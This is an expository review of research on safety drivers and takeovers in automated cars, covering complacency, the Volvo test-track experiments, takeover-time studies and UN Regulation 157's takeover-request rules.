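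The most serious irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" barely applies to an early prototype. The irony is that companies automated plants because the computer did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check the computer. With an immature self-driving car, the person is the better driver and can easily see that the car shouldn't pass a stopped school bus. The irony starts to apply later, when the car may brake for a pedestrian the driver hasn't seen, and a driver who overrides the braking puts that pedestrian in danger.

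Training and well-planned shifts can do a lot to offset lost practice, but they can only partly prevent lapses in attention. If Koopman and Osyk are right, the driver most needs a second operator when failures become rare, which is also when a developer may be tempted to remove that operator.

### How much time the driver has

Even an alert driver needs time. The driver has to notice the danger, judge what it means and move a hand or foot, and then the car has to respond. A takeover prevents the crash only if

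*t*(notice) + *t*(judge) + *t*(act) + *t*(vehicle) ≤ *t*(available)

where *t*(available) runs from the first sign of danger to the collision. Subtracting *t*(vehicle) leaves the time budget. Experiments have measured how long people take over their part, and the answer depends heavily on what they were doing beforehand.

A car travelling at 30 mph on a clear, dry road approaches a stopped car that comes into view 100 metres ahead. If hard braking takes 13 metres, the driver has 6.5 seconds before they must brake, which is enough time to glance at the mirror and look back at the road.

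A sudden swerve is very different. If the car is 1 metre from a truck in the next lane and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the gap closes in

1 m / (1 m/s) = 1 second

Stopping the car's sideways movement takes up part of that second, so the person has less than a second to notice, judge and act. The movement takes a moment to build up, which adds a little time, but at first it looks like an ordinary correction within the lane. Resting fingers on the wheel shortens the time needed to act, but not the time needed to notice or judge.

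Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process shouldn't be built either. Self-driving cars can have such a response. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes separate safety subsystems with a simple job, such as bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional methods. Boredom can't impair such a subsystem as it can a human supervisor, but stopping the car won't always undo a swerve.

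### Waiting to see whether the car will act

The driver has less than the full 6.5 seconds to respond to the stopped car, because they also have to work out whether the automated system is about to brake. For the first few seconds, the car behaves the same whether or not it has detected the obstacle.

If the system normally brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it should start about 45 metres from the stopped car. Only after that point does the missing deceleration show that something is wrong. A driver who waits for this evidence has 2.4 seconds left before hard braking must begin. In general, with *b* for the system's usual braking and *a* for hard braking, the time left is

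*T* = (*v*/2) × (1/*b* − 1/*a*)

If the system normally brakes later and harder, at 4 metres per second squared, the driver has only 0.7 seconds. A gentle driving style is more comfortable, and it also makes the car easier to supervise because the driver can see its failures earlier.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls a failure that comes without a warning a silent failure, and notes that such failures can start in perception, decision-making or control. The paper is about displays that show the supervisor what the system intends to do next. In the example above, a display that announced "braking for stopped vehicle" at 100 metres could save the driver the wait. It would be less useful if the car detected the obstacle correctly but then failed to brake. It also takes the driver's eyes or attention off the road for a moment.

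Knowing what the car plans to do should help a safety driver with a large share of failures. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. Among those with a known cause, errors in predicting other road users' behavior made up about 24%, planning errors 21% and perception errors 17%. A driver who looks only at the road can't see a wrong prediction until the car starts to act on it.

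### Taking over early or late

Waiting uses up the time available to intervene, so the safest habit is to take over at the first doubt. According to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a commentary on the state's figures, companies generally tell their drivers to do this, and often there was no real problem. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reported that Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of Cruise, compared the urge to take over to wanting to grab the wheel from the back seat of someone else's car. He said in GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder And CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time For New* (2020) that once traffic reaches a certain complexity, even a well-trained and attentive person finds it "nearly impossible" not to touch the wheel.

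Early takeovers have a safety cost too, since a driver who brakes for nothing may surprise the car behind. If drivers make *u* unnecessary takeovers per mile and a fraction *c* of them cause a crash, the crash rate becomes

*R* = *f* × *m* + *u* × *c*

In the second row of the table, a more cautious crew that halved its misses would prevent one crash per million miles. Even if that caution led to 10,000 extra takeovers over the same distance, it would still reduce crashes overall as long as fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those takeovers caused one. Light steering corrections probably cause crashes at well below that rate, but hard braking on a busy freeway may not.

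The main drawback of early intervention is the lost test data. A late takeover gives engineers a clearer record of the failure, but it leaves less time and room to avoid hurting people nearby. The developer gets the data, while pedestrians and other drivers share the risk without having agreed to it. This is a good reason to prefer early takeovers and accept that the missing data will have to come from simulation.

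Early takeovers also make disengagement counts hard to interpret. The count includes failures that drivers caught and unnecessary takeovers, but omits failures that drivers missed. If a crew comes to trust the car and stops making precautionary takeovers, the count falls even though the software is no better. It also falls if a company picks easier routes, which Vogt said companies did for their demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues concluded that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

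Outsiders can't separate these causes from the public reports alone. People started 86% of the disengagements that Khan and colleagues examined, some out of "an abundance of caution". Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of what happened.

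## Experiments on people who watch the automation drive

Bainbridge's case against human supervision was based on industrial plants, and the miss rates in the last section's table were invented. Experimenters have tried to measure real miss rates by giving people a machine that works well, letting them get used to it, and then making it fail.

### Vigilance and complacency in the laboratory

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them over time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it affects even people who aren't relying on automation, such as a lookout on a ship at night. Automation complacency, by contrast, comes from experience with a machine that works. A break should help with the vigilance decrement, but a rested driver may trust the car as much as before.

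Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the person was supposed to catch. For some people the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

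After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

That second result is fairly good news for safety drivers, who are supposed to have only one job, and it supports giving the typing to a second operator. However, half an hour at a computer is much shorter than a shift, and a safety driver's job includes watching both the traffic and the car's response to it.

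The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't settle whether Koopman and Osyk were right that better software makes people worse supervisors. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies that comes closer to settling it. With more automation, operators did better at routine work but were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering from failures. But "more automation" here means that the machine does more of the job, not that it fails less often.

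*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it. The review also covered automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice. They may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error) or follow advice that is wrong (a commission error). A second operator could make an omission error by not looking for a pedestrian the display doesn't show. According to the review, training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and it can affect teams as well as individuals.

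### Volvo's test-track experiments

Victor and colleagues tested the same problem in a real car. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automation or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 as it followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on a rural test track in Sweden with no other traffic. The XC90 steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for 30 minutes.

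Then the lead car swerved round an obstacle, either a filled garbage bag or a balloon in the shape of a stationary car. Participants could have seen the obstacle from a bend more than 10 seconds earlier, before the lead car hid it again. When the lead car swerved, the obstacle was about 60 metres ahead, or 3 seconds away. By the time-budget formula, a car braking hard from that speed needs 27 metres to stop, so participants had 1.7 seconds to start braking. They had slightly longer to start steering round the obstacle.

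The researchers told the first 30 people that the car could drive itself the whole way but that they should supervise it anyway. These people got no reminders to watch the road, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself, 2 seconds before impact. Everyone in the group looked away from the road at least once for more than 2 seconds, and 11 looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds. The longest lapse was 39.6 seconds, when one participant gazed at the middle of the steering wheel. One person was asleep when the car reached the obstacle, and pressed the accelerator when the test leader asked for the brake. Only one person steered before the car began braking.

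For the other 76 people, the car did not brake, so anyone who did nothing would hit the obstacle. All 76 got warnings when they looked away for too long, for example after a single glance of 3.4 seconds. Sixteen had read a two-page manual about their responsibility and the car's limits. The other 60 had a half-hour class, with videos, explaining that the car would not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half of those 60 also got a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than 5 seconds.

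| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | People | Hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Gaze | Bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom | Gaze | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Classroom | Gaze | Car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Classroom | Gaze and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Classroom | Gaze and hands | Car | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| All | | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

With 76 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

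Experiencing an earlier failure didn't protect people either. For the 16 with the manual, the car had drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that people may regain their trust within 15 minutes, or that a failure of one kind doesn't prepare them for another.

Victor and colleagues think the drivers crashed mainly because they expected the car to act. In interviews, drivers who crashed mostly said that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it wasn't going to do anything. The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. On this account, a person supervising the car must see the obstacle and also understand that avoiding it is their job.

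### How far to trust the 28%

The figure can't be used as a miss rate for supervised cars in general, because the researchers designed the obstacle to appear late. Drivers have much more time to respond to most of the failures described in earlier sections, such as a car starting to pass a stopped school bus.

The figure may also be too high even for this kind of obstacle. Participants knew they were in a study, the obstacle was soft, and two test leaders sat in the car, one of them a backup safety driver. Some of those who hit the bag said that doing so probably wouldn't have been dangerous in a controlled test, and two said they had decided not to intervene. People would probably behave differently with a real car in front of them.

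Nobody in the experiments drove the course by hand, so some of the 21 drivers who crashed might have done so without any automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, did include manual driving. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when a hands-off Level 2 system was driving. When driving manually, most responded to hazards proactively. The delay is therefore probably real, but we can't tell from that study how many of Volvo's crashes the delay caused.

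The study also had no comparison group that had to avoid the obstacle without reminders. The first 30 people can't serve as one because their car braked for them, and most people in the later groups didn't start steering until less than 2 seconds before the obstacle anyway. The study shows only that many drivers crashed despite the reminders, which might still have prevented many other crashes.

The claim that drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle also needs a small qualification. Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, about 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Almost everyone was looking ahead for the final 2 seconds, but some who crashed may have looked back too late to understand what was happening.

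### Noticing the obstacle and waiting

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the recordings of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response. After the obstacle, each driver had also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 21 hit the obstacle, compared with none of the 30 who reported low or middling trust.

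| Median time before reaching the obstacle | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel, if they started off it | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Start of steering | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Both groups noticed that something was unusual at about the same time, but the trusting drivers started to steer 0.8 seconds later, in which time a car at 70 km/h covers 16 metres. They seem to have been waiting to see whether the car would act, and that wait takes up much of the time a safety driver has to respond. About half of the drivers who crashed never started to steer.

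Trust may not have caused all of the delay. The drivers rated their trust after they had hit or missed the obstacle, so those who hit it may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't acted. High trust alone also wasn't enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. They seem to have noticed it sooner than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

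Where drivers look earlier in the drive is linked to their risk of crashing. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the half hour before the obstacle, in which 70% of the drivers who went on to crash had paid little visual attention to the road. Other warning signs were an unusually fixed stare ahead and slow responses to reminders. A camera that recorded these habits over a whole drive might identify drivers who need a break or retraining, even if it couldn't show whether someone was ready to act at a particular moment.

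### Sleepiness and longer exposure

Three of the 30 people in Volvo's first group reported extreme sleepiness after at most half an hour of supervising. Two of the 76 people in the later groups, who got reminders and fuller instructions, also reported it. These numbers are too small to show that the reminders kept people awake, but they show that supervising can quickly make someone drowsy.

Flynn-Evans and colleagues compared supervising a self-driving vehicle with driving by hand in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving* (2021). According to the title, supervision revealed sleepiness that manual driving had hidden. If so, drivers can't judge whether they are fit for a shift by how alert they felt on the drive to work, because steering keeps a tired person alert and the test car does the steering itself.

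An early Google trial, in 2012, lasted weeks instead of minutes. Google lent employees cars with a highway driving system for their commutes, on condition that they watched the road all the time, and told them that cameras would be recording. It later described one employee who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat. The company gave up on cars that an owner has to supervise and concentrated on cars that need no driver. The trial had no comparison group, and Google published an anecdote instead of a count of lapses, so we don't know how common they were. The trial still gives some reason to think that Volvo's results aren't limited to test tracks.

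### Measuring a safety driver's attention

Most driver-monitoring cameras check whether a person is facing the road, but a safety driver can face the road and still miss a cyclist. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues therefore tried to measure whether drivers looked at the objects around them.

An infrared camera recorded which way the driver's head was pointing, while the car's cameras and laser scanner located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Software then calculated the share of those objects within a narrow band in front of the driver's face, with objects just outside it given half weight. A clustering method sorted each lap into "regular" or "low" attention according to how the driver behaved at a busy junction.

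Seven people in Sydney took turns playing the safety driver, for a total of 25 laps.

| Lap | Drivers | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 |
| Second | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 3 |
| Fourth to seventh | 1 | 3 of 4 laps |

Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the decline to growing confidence in the car, but the drivers were also getting to know the route. Someone who has already passed a row of parked cars has less reason to look at them again. Having the same people drive laps by hand would help separate the two explanations.

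It's also unclear what "low" means in practice. The clustering method divides any set of laps into two groups, even if every driver is attentive enough, and nobody checked whether drivers in the low group were more likely to miss a hazard. Head direction is also only a rough guide to where a driver is looking.

A more serious problem for test vehicles is that the system gets its list of objects from the car. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the system won't mark the driver down for failing to look at that pedestrian, even though this is when the safety driver matters most. Developers could avoid this problem by using separate sensors for the attention monitor, or by checking recordings afterwards with slower, more accurate software.

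Other researchers look for physical signs that a person is ready to take over. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator study of 38 drivers at Villanova University that measured sweating, heartbeat and activity at the front of the brain. While the car drove itself, participants did nothing, held a conversation, or listened to a sequence and compared each item with the one two places earlier. They then heard a spoken alert to take over because of a pedestrian or a crashed car.

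The type of hazard mattered much more than the task. Drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed car. The conversation and the memory task changed those times by less than a second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't mean that distraction is harmless to a safety driver. Timing started when the driver first touched a control, so the measure leaves out any earlier delay. Every driver also got an alert that something was wrong, which a test vehicle may not give. The pedestrian stopped in the road, whereas the crashed car blocked one lane, so the difference in results between the two hazards probably comes partly from what each required drivers to do.

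The sweat measurements were no clearer. Drivers had fewer bursts of sweating while talking or doing the memory task than while doing nothing. But the number of bursts per minute didn't differ significantly, so the lower count may partly reflect how long each stretch lasted. Sensors like these may be useful for detecting drowsiness, but developers are far from being able to use them to predict when a driver is about to miss something.

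### Which countermeasures work

The evidence for the remedies that developers use or consider is very uneven. Separating their effect on where people look from their effect on whether people act is useful.

| Countermeasure | Effect on gaze | Effect on readiness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze warnings with fuller instructions | Drivers with a lapse over 8 seconds fell from 11 of 30 to 0 of 16 | Unknown; 5 of the 16 still hit the bag |
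| Hands-on-wheel prompts added to gaze warnings | No significant change | 9 of 30 crashed, against 7 of 30 without the prompts |
| Classroom training on the car's limits | Not measured separately | 16 of 60 crashed, against 5 of 16 with only a manual |
| Removing other tasks | Not measured | Very efficient detection in the laboratory |
| Reliability that changes every 10 minutes | Not measured | Better detection in the laboratory |
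| Adding conversation or a memory task | Not measured | Little change in the manoeuvre after a spoken alert |
| Shorter shifts | Not measured | Not measured |
| A second person | Not measured | Not measured |

Gaze warnings have the best evidence, at least for keeping eyes on the road. Glances of more than 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0% of all glances away from the road. The warnings may not explain the whole drop, because Volvo introduced them together with the fuller instructions. A person in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the warnings by hand, and an automatic camera system may make more mistakes. Even so, warnings are a cheap way to guard against the simplest lapses, such as the Tempe operator's long glances away from the road.

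Hands-on-wheel prompts got drivers to hold the wheel but didn't make them steer any earlier. Seven of the nine prompted drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel. The groups were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from roughly 16 percentage points lower with the prompts to 29 points higher, so a useful benefit is still possible.

Hands on the wheel may also matter more when the car swerves. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver who is holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex, before working out what has gone wrong. They also cite a 2017 study in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a silent drift out of the lane. When a sudden swerve leaves less than a second to respond, a reflex may be the only thing fast enough.

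Giving people extra tasks to keep them awake looks like a poor idea, because in the 1993 experiments people became complacent only when they had other work to do. A task that is part of watching the road, such as calling out hazards, might be different because it directs the driver's attention to the road, but neither the laboratory work nor the Villanova study tested that.

Deliberately changing the machine's reliability helped in the laboratory but is hard to justify in traffic, because a developer would have to make the car drive worse from time to time with other people on the road. Pipkorn and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers would steer more often and trust the system less if it kept to its lane less precisely. This would be less risky, although passengers and engineers would both dislike it.

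The case for shorter shifts is indirect. In the laboratory, people got worse at detection after about 20 minutes, and Volvo's drivers became inattentive within 30. Frequent breaks are therefore a sensible guess, but the experiments didn't test how much performance recovers after a break, or how long the recovery lasts. If Volvo's drivers regained their trust in the car within 15 minutes of seeing it leave its lane, a short break probably won't remove that trust.

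A second person in the car may catch some obstacles that the driver misses. If each of them independently missed 28% of obstacles, both would miss about 8% (0.28 × 0.28), but two people in the same car are not independent. They have seen the same clean drives and learned the same trust, and each may leave it to the other to speak up. The second person also has to notice the danger early enough to warn the driver and leave time to react. With a 3-second warning, a second person may not help at all. The benefit is probably larger for failures that develop slowly, and for keeping the driver awake.

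Victor and colleagues concluded that a system should either do without the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control at all times. Their results are better evidence of the problem than of the proposed solution, because none of their groups shared control with the car.

### Would professional safety drivers do better?

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had never supervised an automated car for a living. Volvo excluded test drivers, and the seven people in Sydney were acting a role. No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many failures professional safety drivers miss during a normal shift.

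Professionals have some clear advantages. Their job is to intervene, and a good briefing tells them what the current software does badly. In an early programme, they also often see the car fail to handle obvious problems, so they should rarely assume, as Volvo's drivers mistakenly did, that it will handle them.

Safety drivers' main disadvantage is that, late in a programme, they may see the car drive well for months. Volvo's participants came to trust their car after half an hour of good driving. The 2010 review found that practice doesn't overcome complacency, which suggests that professional experience won't solve this problem. But the finding comes from other kinds of work and may not fully apply to trained safety drivers.

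An experiment on a closed track could answer much of the question. Researchers could insert a harmless fault at an unpredictable point in a professional driver's ordinary shift, and compare the first hour with the sixth, or a driver alone with a crew of two. They would need about 140 faults to estimate a miss rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points. If each driver faced only one fault, to preserve the surprise, the experiment would need about 140 drivers, which is a lot for one company but feasible for several together.

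## Experiments on drivers asked to take back control

In most of the experiments described so far, the car gave the driver no warning that it was about to fail. A Level 3 system is supposed to give one, called a takeover request. The driver then doesn't have to spot the failure, but a driver who has been reading may not know what is on the road.

### From the alert to stable control

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide a takeover into perceiving the alert, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet into position, and acting. Some of these steps overlap, but for a driver who is looking at a phone when the car beeps to warn of a crash ahead, they look roughly like this.

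| Step | What the driver does | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hears, feels or sees the request | The clock starts |
| Eyes to road | Looks up from the phone | Eye tracker |
| Hands to wheel | Puts the phone down and takes the wheel | Touch sensor, video or a button press |
| Understanding | Works out where the crash and the other cars are | Glances at mirrors, questionnaires |
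| Choice | Decides whether to brake or change lanes | Rarely measured directly |
| First deliberate input | Steers or brakes on purpose | Wheel turned more than 2 degrees, or brake pedal pressed more than 10% |
| Stable control | Settles at a safe speed and distance | Harshest braking and steering, closest approach |

An international standard defines takeover time as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving". In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate steering or braking, which is the definition the review adopts.

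The first touch of the wheel is a poor measure of readiness because it is largely a reflex. Earlier studies cited in the review found that the time drivers take to get into position hardly varies with the traffic situation. If drivers grab the wheel equally fast on an empty road and in heavy traffic, their speed doesn't show whether they are aware of a car in the next lane. Among the Volvo drivers who were prompted to hold the wheel and still crashed, most had their hands on it.

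Even a driver's first deliberate use of the controls doesn't show that the takeover went well. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

### What makes a takeover slower

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Across 520 groups and conditions, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

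To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
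| A request instead of no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

\* Based on five or fewer experiments.

Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly, partly because they use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a long takeover time can be a sign of a careful takeover. Holding a phone causes a delay without this benefit, because the driver has to put it down before doing anything useful. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

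They also fitted a statistical model that estimates all the effects together. It predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. For an urgent request with a sound alert, a hands-free visual task and no traffic, the model gives a mean of 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by e^0.231, or 1.26, and traffic multiplies it by e^0.182, or 1.20, so a driver with both would take

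2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds

This average is well within the notice given by a car that allows 7 seconds, but drivers would probably take longer on the road than in these experiments. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people were tested under several conditions, and people respond about a second faster the second time. The owner of a real car might go weeks without a request to take over. The averages also leave out the most important outcome, which is a driver not responding at all.

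Another bias may work in the opposite direction, because people in a simulator know they can't get hurt and so may feel less need to hurry. Only five of the experiments used a real car.

### Takeovers at the driver's own pace

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine handovers, such as those before leaving a motorway, rather than the emergencies staged in most takeover experiments. Their 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took over when it prompted them. They were aged 20 to 52 and drove a simulator at 70 mph, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*.

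Drivers asked to take back control took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they were also doing another task.

The experiment shows that some drivers' times can be far from the average when the car leaves the timing to them. It doesn't show that anyone needed 25.7 seconds, because nobody was in a hurry, and with 26 people the slowest time may reflect one unusual moment. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers wanted designers to consider the whole range of times and not just the average.

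Slow responses matter even when the average is short. Liang and colleagues' review quotes an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1.2% of takeovers would last more than 10 seconds. In a fleet that issued 10,000 takeover requests a day, that would be about 120 takeovers. The share depends heavily on the assumed curve, because no experiment of ordinary size can measure responses that rare.

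### How much time should the car give?

Zhang and colleagues summarise older reviews that give rough figures for the time a driver needs to take back control. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seems adequate.

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time suits everyone. With too little time, drivers overreact. Beyond a certain point more time adds little safety, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The review describes this as an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows and then get worse. It proposes that the car should predict how long this driver will take in this situation, and add a buffer:

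time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The rising half of the curve has much better support than the falling half. The review describes the shape only qualitatively, without giving the number of seconds at which the curve turns down. Asking too late is also a more serious error than asking too early, because the car may crash, whereas an early request can be repeated. Until someone measures the falling half, it seems sensible to err toward a longer warning.

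An adaptive budget also depends on the car's ability to predict the driver's response, which turns out to be difficult.

### Knowing the road and having capacity to spare

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to predict takeover performance from drivers' situation awareness and spare capacity. Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives the surroundings, understands them and anticipates what will happen next. Spare capacity is the driver's ability to do the task minus what the task demands. A driver can have plenty of one and little of the other, like a novice who sees every car in heavy traffic but can't find a way through it.

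The 57 participants sat in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. They did memory tasks of varying difficulty while the car drove along a two-lane motorway with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre. The request to take over came 7 seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past it. Each person did this nine times, and 466 of the takeovers were usable.

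The researchers first predicted each response using the driver's age, experience and driving style. They then measured how much the prediction error fell when they added questionnaire answers and eye movements that reflect situation awareness or spare capacity.

| Response | Situation awareness added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the takeover button | 9.2% smaller | No significant change |
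| Looking back at the road | 9.7% smaller | No significant change |
| First deliberate input | 5.6% smaller | 11.8% smaller |
| Driver's own rating of the risk | 13.0% smaller | 25.9% smaller |

This fits the view that a button press and a deliberate input measure different things. Alert drivers reach for the button quickly, but how soon they start to steer on purpose depends more on whether the task feels manageable. A camera that checks alertness could therefore miss a driver who is about to be overwhelmed by the traffic.

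The evidence that spare capacity speeds up a takeover is weaker than the table suggests. Drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, so someone who had just struggled would probably give a low rating. Each request also came within a minute of the start of the drive, so nobody had time to become drowsy or absorbed in something else.

Even with all this information, the typical error in predicting the first deliberate input was 1.12 seconds. That is large for a time budget of 7 seconds, and a production car wouldn't have questionnaire data from its driver. An adaptive system would need a generous buffer, and might then behave much like one with a long fixed time budget.

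### Takeovers on real roads

Takeover times look shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers that took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average Zhang and colleagues found. The drivers may have been more practised or already watching the road. The manufacturers may also have measured different things, since their averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

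The largest recent road study concerns Level 2 cars, whose drivers usually take over without a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings came from equipment running openpilot, an open-source driving system. The car's factory system was in use in about two-thirds of the recordings, and openpilot in the rest.

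Most takeovers had an ordinary reason, such as a turn or a red light. Wang and Zhou reviewed the videos to remove these and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The median gap between the two was 0.08 seconds, but it partly depends on how each system is built, so it is a poor measure of how fast people react.

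Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next 5 seconds than it had been in the previous 5. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

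The switch to manual driving didn't necessarily make things worse. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the driver avoids a collision by slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, at a rate of at least *c*²/2*s*. But the time to collision starts to rise only when that rate exceeds *c*²/*s*, twice the rate needed to avoid a crash. With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, slowing at 2 metres per second squared prevents a crash, yet the time to collision keeps falling until the closing speed has dropped by more than half. Wang and Zhou also can't tell what the system would have done if the driver had left it on.

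Wang and Zhou found signs of danger, such as very hard braking, in 749 of the takeovers. They classified 323 of these as cases where the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match the video. The recordings don't show whether a sensor or some other part of the system was at fault, but a Level 3 car with the same problem might not have issued a takeover request in time.

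The study shows on real roads, with a much larger sample than any simulator study, that the danger often continues after the driver has taken control. It can't show how quickly Level 3 drivers respond, because the drivers in the study were supposed to be watching already and received no request from which to measure a response time. It also can't give a rate of dangerous takeovers per mile, because its data cover only the moments around each takeover.

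### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulators had to choose a number before better data were available. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

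When the car must ask depends on the reason:

- **Planned events**, such as the driver's motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.
- **Unplanned events**, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The car must ask as soon as it detects them.
- **Failures of the system.** The car must ask immediately.
- **An unavailable driver.** The car must ask if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it can't confirm that the driver is available, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it must issue a request.

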